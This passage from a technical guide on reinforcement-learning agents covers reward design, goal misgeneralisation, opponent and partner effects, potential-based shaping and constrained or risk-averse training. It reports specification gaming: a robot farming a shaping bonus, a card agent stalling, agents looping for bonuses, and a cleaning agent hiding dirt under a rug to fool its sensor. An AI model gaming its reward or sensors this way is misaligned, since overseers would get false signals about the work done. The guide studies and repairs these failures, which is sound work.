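Laying bombs is worthwhile only if x is below about 8 percent. At 40 percent, laying bombs has a value of −0.97, so an inexperienced agent does better by hiding. Once it stops laying bombs, it also stops practising the escape that would lower x.

An ordinary entropy bonus is too weak to prevent this. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) gives 0.01 as the standard weight. At that weight, the two-way formula gives an action that lowers the expected return by 0.05 a probability below 1 percent. A bomb with a 40 percent chance of turning a draw into a loss lowers the expected return by 0.4, eight times as much.

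Gao and colleagues trained Pommerman agents with PPO against opponents that never moved, adding small rewards for things such as clearing walls. After five days and 400,000 games, the success rate was still zero. They then added a short program that ruled out moves it calculated would lead to certain death, and let the agents choose among the rest. Under the same rewards, the agents learned to win. In later tests against three copies of SimpleAgent, the game's built-in scripted player, they won about 40 percent of their games, compared with about 25 percent for an equally strong player.

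This is a partial version of the scripted-alternative test, because the program handled survival and left the agent to learn the rest. The result shows that the reward already favoured laying bombs for an agent that could escape them. A full script would have shown this too, but the partial one also identified the missing skill.

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to language-model agents that must ask questions before they answer, for example to diagnose a simulated patient. Rewards rose during training, but the questions became no more informative. The researchers kept the questions the same and had hand-written rules or a stronger model interpret the replies. Reward then correlated much more strongly with how informative the questions were. The agent had been asking some useful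 questions, but it interpreted the replies so poorly that those questions added little to its reward.

A demonstrator doesn't have to be an expert. Kartal and colleagues trained agents on a smaller, two-player board with 24 copies of the game running at once. In one copy, a simple search program chose the moves by simulating random continuations, and the network learned to imitate it. These agents learned faster than agents without a demonstrator and played better in the end against a scripted opponent. A program that simulated 75 continuations per move helped more than one that simulated 150. The researchers suspect this is because the weaker program was faster and so provided more examples early on.

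An agent can also lose a good strategy after learning it. In *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues first trained a network to copy SimpleAgent, including its use of bombs, from 50,000 recorded games, then switched to PPO. When the agent went straight to training against SimpleAgent or another fully functional opponent, it forgot basic skills such as blasting wooden walls. Starting with easier opponents helped it keep them. They also had to switch off the entropy bonus, because the default setting damaged the copied skills. So if an agent starts from a demonstration and drifts back to its old habit, this doesn't prove that the reward favours the habit.

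An agent that never lays bombs may be playing sensibly. Gao and colleagues note that opponents often blow themselves up, and the agent gets the same reward then as when it causes the win itself. *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (2018) reports that agents that had not learned early on to lay bombs near wooden walls could still learn to kick an opponent's bomb away or lure the opponent into the bomb's blast, once the researchers had adjusted the discount factor. Hiding could earn more than laying bombs against careless opponents, but it can't win against opponents that never move. The designer should run the scripted alternative against the same opponents that the agent met in training, because the two behaviours may rank differently against others.

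## How to check whether the behaviour depends on the opponents or levels used in training

In Pommerman, whether hiding works depends on the opponents, even though the reward stays the same and correctly represents the goal. A *best reply* is a policy with the highest expected return against a particular opponent or, more loosely, on a particular set of levels. Training pushes an agent towards a best reply to the opponents and levels used in training, and that policy may do badly on different ones.

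To check whether the behaviour depends on the training conditions, the designer freezes the policy, keeps the reward function the same and changes one thing at a time: the opponents, the partners, the layout of the levels or the look of the game. A lower return alone doesn't prove much, because some opponents and levels are harder for everyone, so the designer also needs a comparison, such as a script, a human player or a second agent trained under the new conditions.

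### Opponents that never adapt

The narrowest possible opponent has no decisions to make. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* creates one in Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which each player puts in one chip and may then bet one more. Halfway through training, the researcher took away the first player's option to put in a second chip, so that player had to check and then fold if the second player bet. The second player's best reply is to bet with any card, which wins one chip every hand.

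The study covers six learning algorithms. When both sides play correctly, the first player loses about 0.06 chips per hand. After the change, it lost much more:

| Algorithm | First player's average result per hand |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, SARSA | −0.93 |
| DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) | −0.99 |
| PPO, REINFORCE (methods that adjust action probabilities directly) | −0.50 |
| NFSP (a method that also averages its past strategies) | −0.51 |

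The study counts all six results as collapses, but only the first three clearly are. Q-learning and SARSA picked a random action 15 percent of the time, and half of those actions were checks, after which the first player breaks even on average. An opponent that otherwise always bets would therefore win about 0.925 chips per hand, which almost exactly matches the measured figure. DQN had reduced its random actions to 1 percent, which explains why its figure is higher. But an opponent that tossed a coin between betting and checking would win 0.50 chips per hand, so the other three results don't show that those algorithms settled on one behaviour.

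Letting the first player make one real decision, whether to call or fold after a bet, prevented the collapse. With Q-learning, that player lost only 0.065 chips per hand. The fully restricted player lost only about 0.22 chips per hand to an opponent that had learned correct play beforehand and then stopped learning, so most of its losses in the collapse were due to the opponent continuing to adapt.

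These results apply directly to few ordinary games, because the games studied were small and players rarely lose every choice. In a cooperative game, forcing one player's moves lowered the team's score only from 1.57 to 1.44. The closest everyday equivalent is a scripted opponent. A script may react to events, but it never learns, so an agent can settle on one reply to it without being penalised for predictability. Replacing the script with a challenger that trains against the frozen agent, as Littman did in the soccer game, shows whether a learning opponent can exploit that reply.

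### Why AlphaStar trained against a league

In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponent does adapt. But both can cycle through the same strategies. As in rock-paper-scissors, strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. An agent that trains only against its latest version can move from A to C to B and back to A, forgetting at each stage how to handle its earlier strategies.

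Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give this as a reason for training AlphaStar against a league of opponents. The league included saved copies of earlier agents and grew to almost 900 players over 44 days. It had three kinds of learner:

- **Main agents** played against past and present members of the league, and more often against those that tended to beat them.
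- **Main exploiters** played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

In a smaller comparison, plain self-play produced an agent with a high rating that forgot more, as measured by its lowest win rate against any of its past versions. A designer can run the same test with saved copies of an agent, and should look at the worst result as well as the average.

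DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes its system as the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without game restrictions. League training was only part of the reason, because the agents also started by imitating human games and were penalised during training for drifting too far from human play. Vinyals and colleagues also note that AlphaStar's rating, above 99.8 percent of ranked players, came from anonymous games. The rating doesn't directly measure how AlphaStar would do against people who could play it repeatedly and look for a weakness.

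### When the safe choice is the collapse

Partners can trap an agent too. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, use payoffs like these:

| Your choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
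|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | −10 |
| Hare | 3 | 1 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability q, then

stag = 4q − 10(1 − q) = 14q − 10

hare = 3q + 1(1 − q) = 2q + 1

Stag is the better choice only if q is above 11/12, or about 92 percent. Two stag hunters earn 4 each and two hare hunters earn 1 each, but in either pair, a player who switches alone earns less. This makes each pair of choices a *Nash equilibrium*.

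Suppose two learners start with random probabilities of hunting stag, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both start below 11/12, each earns more from hares, so each hunts stag less often, which makes stag even worse for the other. So at least one must start above 11/12, which has a probability of 1 − (11/12)², or 16 percent. Tang and colleagues prove that the chance of both learning to hunt stag is no higher than this. If both adjust their probabilities at the same rate in small steps, they learn to hunt stag only if their starting probabilities add up to more than 22/12, which happens about 1.4 percent of the time. Tang and colleagues also ran PPO on four versions of the game, in which a lone stag hunter lost between 5 and 100 points, and the pairs rarely learned to hunt stag.

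The collapsed agent in this game is cautious, unlike the reckless one in the earlier examples of attacking monsters, and it earns a quarter of what it could. The scripted-alternative test can give the wrong answer here. A scripted stag hunter paired with the collapsed agent scores −10, which suggests that the reward favours hares. The designer has to script both players to see that the reward favours the stag.

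Hunting stag is the better choice if the two agents will always play together, but the cautious choice, hunting hare, may be right if the agent will meet strangers. With a partner that hunts stag 80 percent of the time, stag is worth 1.2 and hare 2.6. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports the same trade-off in a longer version of the game. Less cautious pairs earned team returns near 60 and the most cautious about 20. When the researchers made the partner's behaviour noisier, the cautious agents kept most of their return, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply.

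Good self-play scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent will do well with new partners. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that copies of an agent in a cooperative game gain by avoiding each other's weaknesses, rather than attacking them as they would in a competitive game, so the weaknesses remain. Training a partner to make the agent score badly doesn't solve this, because the partner can lower the score just by not cooperating. Lauffer and colleagues instead require every test partner to be a best reply to at least one possible teammate. A quicker check is to pair the agent with agents from other training runs.

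### Finding the better equilibrium by changing the reward

Tang and colleagues' remedy, *reward randomisation*, is also useful for diagnosis. It works as follows:

1. Make several copies of the game with randomly altered rewards.
2. Train a separate pair of agents on each copy.
3. Score every pair under the original reward and keep the best.
4. If necessary, train that pair further on the original game.

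For the Stag Hunt, the researchers draw each of the four payoffs at random between −1 and 1. They prove that N copies produce at least one stag-hunting pair with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, which is over 99 percent for ten copies. In the original game, each fresh start succeeds 1.4 percent of the time, so ten starts would produce at least one such pair only about 13 percent of the time.

If a new pair outscores the collapsed one in step 3, the designer can draw the same conclusion as from a successful scripted alternative, without having to write a script.

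In larger games, the researchers keep the same rewarded events but randomise the size of each reward. In Monster-Hunt, two agents move on a five-by-five grid. An agent gets 2 points for eating an apple, both get 5 for catching a monster together, and an agent that meets the monster alone loses 2. Some pairs trained on altered rewards learned to stand together and wait for the monster. After more training under the original reward, the agents met up and walked towards it. Six other methods, including exploration bonuses and a shared reward, found lower-scoring strategies.

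Reward randomisation's most impressive results come from a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. When agents lost no points for losing mass, it reached an average score of 8.9, compared with 3.3 for a population of agents trained in parallel and 3.2 for an exploration bonus. Some of this gain looks like an exploit. An agent earned points for eating part of its partner, and the partner lost none, so the two could feed each other repeatedly. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the high score to agents sacrificing mass in this way, which resembles the recharging shields in StarCraft. When agents did lose points for losing mass, the scores were much closer, at 4.3, 3.8 and 2.8 respectively.

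The payoff table alone doesn't determine which behaviour agents learn. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) built eight versions of a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Agents earned 25 points each for catching the stag together and 2 for gathering a plant, and lost 1 for meeting the stag alone. At these payoffs, hunting is worthwhile even if the partner hunts only 12 percent of the time. Yet in three of the four versions in which the stag moved at random, the agents ended up gathering plants, for a combined score of about 4 out of a possible 50. Longer training and a search for better settings didn't help.

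Yasir and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the environment. That is only part of the explanation, because the agents avoided settling on plants in one version where the stag moved randomly and started in a random place, but not in a simpler version where it started in a fixed place. A single policy that controlled both agents also gathered plants in the same three versions. Distrust between partners can't explain that result, so the cause was probably at least partly poor exploration, since two untrained agents seldom reach a wandering stag at the same moment. When the researchers removed the reward for plants during the first half of training and added a small penalty per step, the agents learned to hunt and kept hunting after the original rewards were restored.

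Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) changed the learning rule but kept the rewards the same in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*. In the Stag Hunt, agents reached cooperative outcomes more often when their updates took their partner's learning into account. So when a pair settles on the poorer equilibrium, the reward may not need changing.

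### Moving the coin

An agent's behaviour can depend on its training levels even when it has no opponents or partners. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents whose only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging enemies competently.

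Several habits could explain this, such as running right or heading for the wall that always stood beside the coin. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right. PPO also trains a second network to estimate future reward, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. A designer who relied on those estimates would therefore have wrongly predicted what the agent would do.

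A count of coins collected can also mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59 percent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A designer who moves the target should also measure how often an agent that ignores it would hit it by accident.

Langosco and colleagues found a related habit in a maze game where the agent uses keys to open chests and is rewarded only for the chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. It had never been rewarded for keys, so searching the reward function for a mistake would have found nothing.

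### Changing the details that should not matter

Visual cues can be harder to spot than positions. In the Atari game Pong, the built-in opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height indicates the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that learned to rely on the opponent's paddle. Their returns fall if the opponent is invisible or stands still while the ball approaches the agent, although neither change makes the ball harder to hit. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent had seemed to be using the right information.

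Blüml and colleagues changed 15 Atari games, mostly in ways that should have made them easier or left their difficulty unchanged, such as stopping the traffic in a road-crossing game. About 130 people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. They scored higher on the changed version in 13 of the games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard learning algorithms tested, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15, and the other algorithms lost more.

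These drops show that the agents depended on details of the original games, but they don't always show which details. An agent may be following the wrong cue, or it may be confused by an unfamiliar screen. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these cases by checking whether the agent still competently pursues some other goal, as the CoinRun agent did. An agent that freezes or moves erratically has lost its skill and needs a different fix.

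It is also hard to guess which cue an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, and those agents tended to follow shape more than colour.

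Brown and Young tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. For each agent, they gave every object a single score. These scores predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often, with about 90 percent accuracy on pairs that weren't used to calculate them. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never met in training. Preferences from a first stage of training also survived a second stage with a different target. A designer who retrains an agent on new levels should check whether the old behaviour returns when the old cue is present again.

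### A sound reward and too little information

Langosco and colleagues distinguish this fault from a wrong reward by how much reward the agent gets when it misbehaves. The boat in CoastRunners earned a high reward while it circled, but the reward function in CoinRun correctly gives the agent nothing when it runs past the coin. So when an agent goes wrong under changed conditions, the designer can measure its reward with the original reward function. If the reward stays high, the reward function is probably at fault. If it falls while the agent still plays skilfully, the training conditions were probably too narrow.

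The task was still underspecified. On every CoinRun training level, "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward, so nothing in the agent's experience favoured the first, and more practice on those levels would not have helped. The reward would have distinguished the two goals if the coin had been moved during training. In the miniature boat race, by contrast, racing and stepping back and forth earned the same reward however long the agent played on that track.

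A few informative levels may not be enough either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a mouse that gets a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the corner of a maze. Suppose each level is worth at most 1 point and the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that stops within 0.01 points of the best possible average return can leave the habit in place.

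In their experiments, ordinary training kept producing the wrong habit until about 10 percent of levels had the cheese away from the corner. In another maze, where the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1 percent was enough. Langosco and colleagues got much better results in CoinRun by moving the coin in 2 percent of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication of the CoinRun experiment, reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level taught the agent to find them anywhere. No single percentage will suit every game, so the designer has to repeat the test with the target moved.

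Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward remains correct in these rare levels, but warn that in practice it may not. A designer who has only seen the coin at the end of the level has had no reason to check what the reward function does when the coin is elsewhere.

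## How to choose a repair

A repair should change whatever caused the habit and leave the rest of the training alone. A designer who rewrites the reward, swaps the opponents and changes the learning algorithm all at once may get a better agent, but won't know which change helped. The checks in the previous sections point to different repairs, and each has a cost:

| What the checks found | Repair | Main cost |
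|---|---|---|
| The reward pays at least as much for the habit as for the better strategy | Change the base reward | The new reward may have its own exploit |
| The agent farms a shaping reward | Rebuild the shaping reward from a potential function | A poor potential slows learning |
| The reward leaves out a danger | Add a penalty, a constraint or a risk-averse objective | The agent may become timid, and somebody has to define the danger |
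| The agent never learned a strategy that pays more | Guide it, show it examples, or train several strategies | Needs a map, a demonstrator or much more training |
| The opponents or levels were too narrow | Vary them, for example by training against a league | More training, and the reward must also be right in the new conditions |

The *base reward* is the reward before the designer adds any shaping reward.

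### Guidance that a loop cannot farm

Shaping rewards go wrong easily. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), give the example of a soccer robot that earns a reward for scoring and a smaller one for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it again and again, and never tries to score. The designer could reduce the reward for getting the ball, but Parr notes that the right balance is hard to find.

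Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that needs no such balancing. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ, which gives every state a number, usually higher for more promising states. Without discounting, the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is the difference:

F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains points for moving to a better state and loses the same number for moving back. If it goes from A to B to C and back to A, its bonuses are

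[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Around any closed loop, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is zero.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper, illustrates this with four states in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Each move between the four states costs 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. To encourage the agent to go right, a designer might naively add 3 points for each rightward move between the four states. Alternatively, the designer could give the states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and give the goal 9 as well:

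| | No bonus | Naive bonus | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step right | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One step left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One step right and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight from the first state to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the naive bonus, every round trip earns a point and the agent can still collect the 100 afterwards, so it always gains by delaying the goal further. With the potential, the agent loses 2 points on each round trip, as it did before the designer added anything. But a step to the right still earns 2 points immediately, so the agent gets guidance long before it first reaches the goal.

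With a discount factor γ, the bonus becomes

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The bonus at step t counts for γᵗ of its full amount, so over an episode of T steps the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the later intermediate terms cancel in the same way. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

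People sometimes conclude that a loop earns no shaping reward at all. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this is too strong once there is discounting. Suppose that γ is 0.9, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and the agent is three steps away. If it steps closer and then back, its bonuses are

closer: 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2

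back: 0.9 × (−3) − (−2) = −0.7

total = 1.2 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = 0.57

So this loop does earn something. But it delays the bonuses for the rest of the journey by two steps, which reduces their value from 3 points to 0.81 × 3 = 2.43. The bonuses total 3 points with or without the loop. Looping also delays the real reward at the goal, so the agent still ends up worse off.

The potential has to be zero at the end of an episode because each step takes away the potential that the previous step added. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, no further step follows a terminal state, so any potential there would stay in the return. If winning and losing had different potentials, the shaping would change how much the agent prefers one to the other. (In the four-state example, a potential of 9 at the goal is harmless because there is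 only one way to finish.)

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus for moving between states can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment. Such a bonus may still be safe in a particular game. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone prevents repeated collection but can still change which route the agent prefers. For example, a checkpoint worth 20 points will attract an agent whenever the detour loses it fewer than 20 points.

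Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared the two kinds of bonus in training. Their PPO agents crossed a nine-by-nine grid while seeing only the cells near them. The naive bonus rewarded getting closer to the goal and did not penalise moving away. None of the 20 runs with it learned the task, and the final policies looped in almost every test episode. The researchers calculated that going back and forth between two neighbouring cells earns about 2 points after discounting. Walking to the goal earns at most 1 point for arriving and about 1 more in progress bonuses, even before discounting. With a potential based on the same distances, only 3 of 20 runs failed to learn.

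### When the base reward is wrong

A potential doesn't change the ranking of policies, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking. In the invented boat race, with a discount factor of 0.99, circling was worth 128 points and finishing was worth 106. A potential that rises towards the finishing line adds the same amount to both, so circling stays about 22 points ahead. The potential might steer the boat down the course early in training, but a boat that learned well would return to circling.

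This also makes a potential useful for diagnosis. If adding one permanently ends the habit, the better strategy probably already scored at least as high as the habit under the base reward.

When the base reward does favour the habit, the designer has to change that reward. In a boat race, that might mean rewarding each target only once per episode, or giving a larger reward for finishing. It often takes more than one revision. *Reward Shaping* (2026), a write-up of one person's hobby project, describes three versions of a reward for an agent that fights battles in the card game Slay the Spire 2. The example is small and informal, but it includes the numbers for each version.

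1. **Winning only.** The agent got 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. This reward matched the goal, but a fight takes 20 to 30 actions and an untrained agent won only 1 or 2 percent of the time. After thousands of episodes it still played almost at random.
2. **Keeping health.** The agent lost points for losing health and gained some for killing enemies. Its win rate rose to between 40 and 50 percent, but fights that should take five or six turns ran past 40. Enemies attack when the player ends a turn, so the agent played useless cards to put that off.
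3. **Health, time and winning.** The agent lost 2 points times the fraction of its health that it lost, and 0.01 for each turn. A loss cost 1 point, and a win earned 1 point plus the fraction of health remaining. The win rate rose to between 70 and 85 percent, and fights took four to eight turns.

The developer noticed the stalling in the graph of episode length, while the win rate still looked good. According to the write-up, the problem was that the second reward counted damage per step instead of per fight. That explanation is incomplete. Training adds up the rewards over the whole fight, so spreading the same damage over more turns gains nothing unless discounting makes the later damage count for less.

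The method of comparing returns shows what the third reward asks for. Suppose the agent starts at full health, cannot heal, and finishes a fight of n turns with a fraction h of its health. Without discounting,

win = (1 + h) − 2(1 − h) − 0.01n = 3h − 1 − 0.01n

loss = −1 − 2 − 0.01n = −3 − 0.01n

For fights of the same length, a win is worth at least 2 points more than a loss, as it should be. The agent can still stall, but doing so now lowers its reward. A 40-turn win loses 0.34 points more to turn penalties than a 6-turn win, so the extra 34 turns would be worthwhile to the agent only if they saved more than about 11 percent of its health. The developer changed several parts of the reward at once, so the results don't show how much the turn penalty contributed.

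### Setting a limit on a danger

If the reward leaves out a danger, and the designer knows what accident rate is acceptable but not what penalty to set, they can use *constrained training*. The designer defines a *cost*, such as 1 for each death, and trains the agent to maximise its return while keeping the average cost within a limit.

The usual method turns the limit into a penalty that adjusts itself:

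training reward = reward − λ × cost

λ ← λ + k × (measured cost − limit), but never below 0

Here λ (lambda) is the *multiplier*, and k is a small positive number that sets how fast λ changes. The penalty grows while the agent breaks the limit and shrinks when the agent is safer than it needs to be.

In the single-round fight from earlier, attacking averages 80 points with a 20 percent risk of death, and the safe move earns 60. Suppose the designer will accept death in 10 percent of games. The multiplier starts at 0, so the agent always attacks. It dies too often, so the multiplier rises. Once the multiplier passes 100, the safe move becomes the better choice. Deaths stop, and the multiplier falls until attacking is the better choice again.

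The best policy within the limit attacks half the time, which gives an average of 70 points and exactly 10 percent deaths. A constrained agent may therefore need to randomise, even in a game where an ordinary agent would not. The multiplier can also keep crossing 100, with the agent switching between always attacking and never attacking. The agent's average death rate over training might then meet the limit even if the copy the designer saves does not.

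The designer still has to define the cost and detect it during training. The limit applies to the average over episodes, so a single episode can exceed it. It also covers only the conditions the agent trains in.

### The cleaning gridworld

The simplest version of the method fixes the multiplier in advance, which makes the method an ordinary penalty. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tried this on a five-by-five grid with four units of dirt and a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the agent's reward is the change in that count. The true reward, which the agent never receives, is the number of units it puts in the bin.

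An agent can exploit the sensor by covering dirt or by picking up a unit and never delivering it. Sensor scores barely differed between two hand-written policies, one that covered dirt and one that worked honestly. Over 20 random layouts, the first scored 24.0 and delivered nothing, while the second scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units on average. An agent trained for 500 episodes on the sensor reward, with some potential-based guidance, covered two units and delivered none.

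Osei then defined a cost of 1 for each covering, plus 1 if the agent is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. With this definition, every episode satisfies an exact identity:

gain in sensor score = units delivered + cost

This follows from how each unit of dirt is counted. If the agent covers the unit, or picks it up and keeps it, the sensor score and the cost each rise by 1. If the agent picks it up and delivers it, the sensor score and the number of deliveries each rise by 1. Dirt that the agent never touches leaves all three unchanged.

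The identity implies that if the rules ended an episode before the cost could exceed some number K, the agent would have to deliver at least as many units as its gain in sensor score minus K. Osei proved this but did not train an agent under such a cap.

The identity also explains why the penalty makes sense here. Subtracting the cost once from the sensor reward leaves the number of deliveries, apart from the effects of discounting. This recovers the true reward, but it requires a complete list of the ways to fool the sensor, which a designer would rarely have in a larger game. Osei also warns that the identity depends on every unit of dirt having just one of these outcomes.

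With a multiplier of 2, the trained agent covered nothing and delivered 2 of the 4 units, up from 0. That is a real improvement in behaviour, but three things make it hard to credit to the penalty:

- The repaired agent also learned from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch.
- It trained for 800 episodes, compared with 500 for the original agent.
- Both agents trained and played on one fixed layout, so they may have learned a route and not a general habit of delivering dirt.

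Osei did not report results for an agent trained with the demonstrations but without the penalty. However, an earlier version of the experiment stored the demonstrations with ordinary experience, which gradually overwrote them, and the agent's deliveries then fell back towards the original level. So the demonstrations probably taught the agent to deliver, though the penalty may have stopped it from hiding dirt.

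The repair was also less complete than the paper suggests. Osei writes that the final policy had no concealment and no abandonment, but the accounting for that episode shows a cost of 1 with no coverings, so the agent must have been holding a unit of dirt at the end. Discounting weakens this part of the penalty because it applies only at the last step. At the discount factor of 0.95 used in training, a penalty of 2 that is at least 14 steps away counts for less than the 1 point for picking up the dirt.

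### Making the agent averse to bad outcomes

A *risk-averse objective* changes how training adds up the possible outcomes, and leaves the rewards themselves alone. A common choice is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which averages only the worst part of the distribution. For the worst quarter of games, the single-round fight comes out like this:

attack = (20 × 0 + 5 × 100) / 25 = 20

safe = 60

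Out of every 100 games in which the agent attacks, 20 end in death with no points, so the worst 25 consist of those 20 and 5 successes. An agent that maximises its average score over the worst quarter of games plays safe, although attacking has the higher average over all games. If the designer used the worst half instead, the two moves would tie at 60.

This kind of caution lowers the agent's score by an average of 20 points per game. It also slows learning, because only the worst games count towards the objective and the agent must play many games to collect enough of them. It cannot make up for a missing penalty either. If the agent kept its 100 points when it died, its worst games would score as well as its best, and it would not learn to be careful.

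A designer who cannot list the dangers in advance needs a safeguard that reacts to unfamiliar situations. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) propose an agent that treats anything new as possibly disastrous. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for a reward as low as −L, where L is a large number. Once the agent expects good rewards, a new scheme can improve them only slightly but could, according to its model, lead to a very large loss.

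The agent keeps a weighted mixture of all the computable models that fit its experience, with more weight on simpler ones. When something happens for the first time, some of those models predict that it will bring −L from then on. If the agent gives such models a combined probability of p, the value it expects is at most

1 − (L + 1) × p

With L at 999, a probability of 0.2 percent is enough to bring this down to −1. A safety rule then transfers control from the agent to a *mentor*, which can be a human or a trusted policy. Mentors also take over at random times, so the agent can learn from what they do without exploring by itself.

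Ebtekar and Cohen prove two results, one about capability and one about safety. The capability result is that, as time goes on, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. The safety result applies to any event that a computer program of K bits can recognise. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own reward-seeking policy will never cause that event unless a mentor has caused it first.

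For a boat, the event might be "five circuits of the lagoon without passing a checkpoint", which takes only a short program to specify. If no mentor ever circled, the agent would not start circling, even if the designer had set no penalty for it and had never thought of the possibility.

However, the assumptions are demanding: the mentors must be safe, the true environment must be among the agent's models, and real rewards must never be negative. Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the L that the guarantee requires. The agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments.

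The mentors would also be needed for a long time. In the schedule used for the capability result, a mentor takes over at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and stays for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. After a million steps, with γ at 0.99, the chance of a takeover is 1 percent per step and each visit lasts about 230 steps, so mentors would still control the agent about 70 percent of the time. After a billion steps, they would control it about a quarter of the time.

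Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad. Its caution could rule out an excellent strategy that no mentor has shown, as well as an exploit. If an agent has settled on one behaviour because it never found a better one, this caution could make the problem worse unless a mentor demonstrates the alternative. A game designer could copy the basic arrangement by having a script take over in unfamiliar situations, but the proofs would not apply to a neural network with a home-made test for novelty.

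### Helping the agent reach a strategy it has missed

If the scripted alternative earned more than the habit, the reward can stay as it is. The agent needs better experience, which an entropy bonus alone rarely provides.

A potential can help here because it changes how soon the agent gets useful feedback. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some learning algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect as using its values as the agent's initial value estimates. A good potential is therefore a good first guess about which states are promising. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is each state's value under the best policy, which would leave the agent almost nothing to learn.

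One of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tasks was an exploration problem of this kind. A line of lava with a single gap separated the agent from the goal. Without guidance, the agents soon learned not to step in the lava, but often never found the gap. The researchers compared a potential based on straight-line distance with one based on the shortest walkable path, running each ten times with a wide and a narrow field of view:

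| | No guidance | Straight line | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success, wide view | 76% | 61% | 93% |
| Final success, narrow view | 71% | 71% | 89% |
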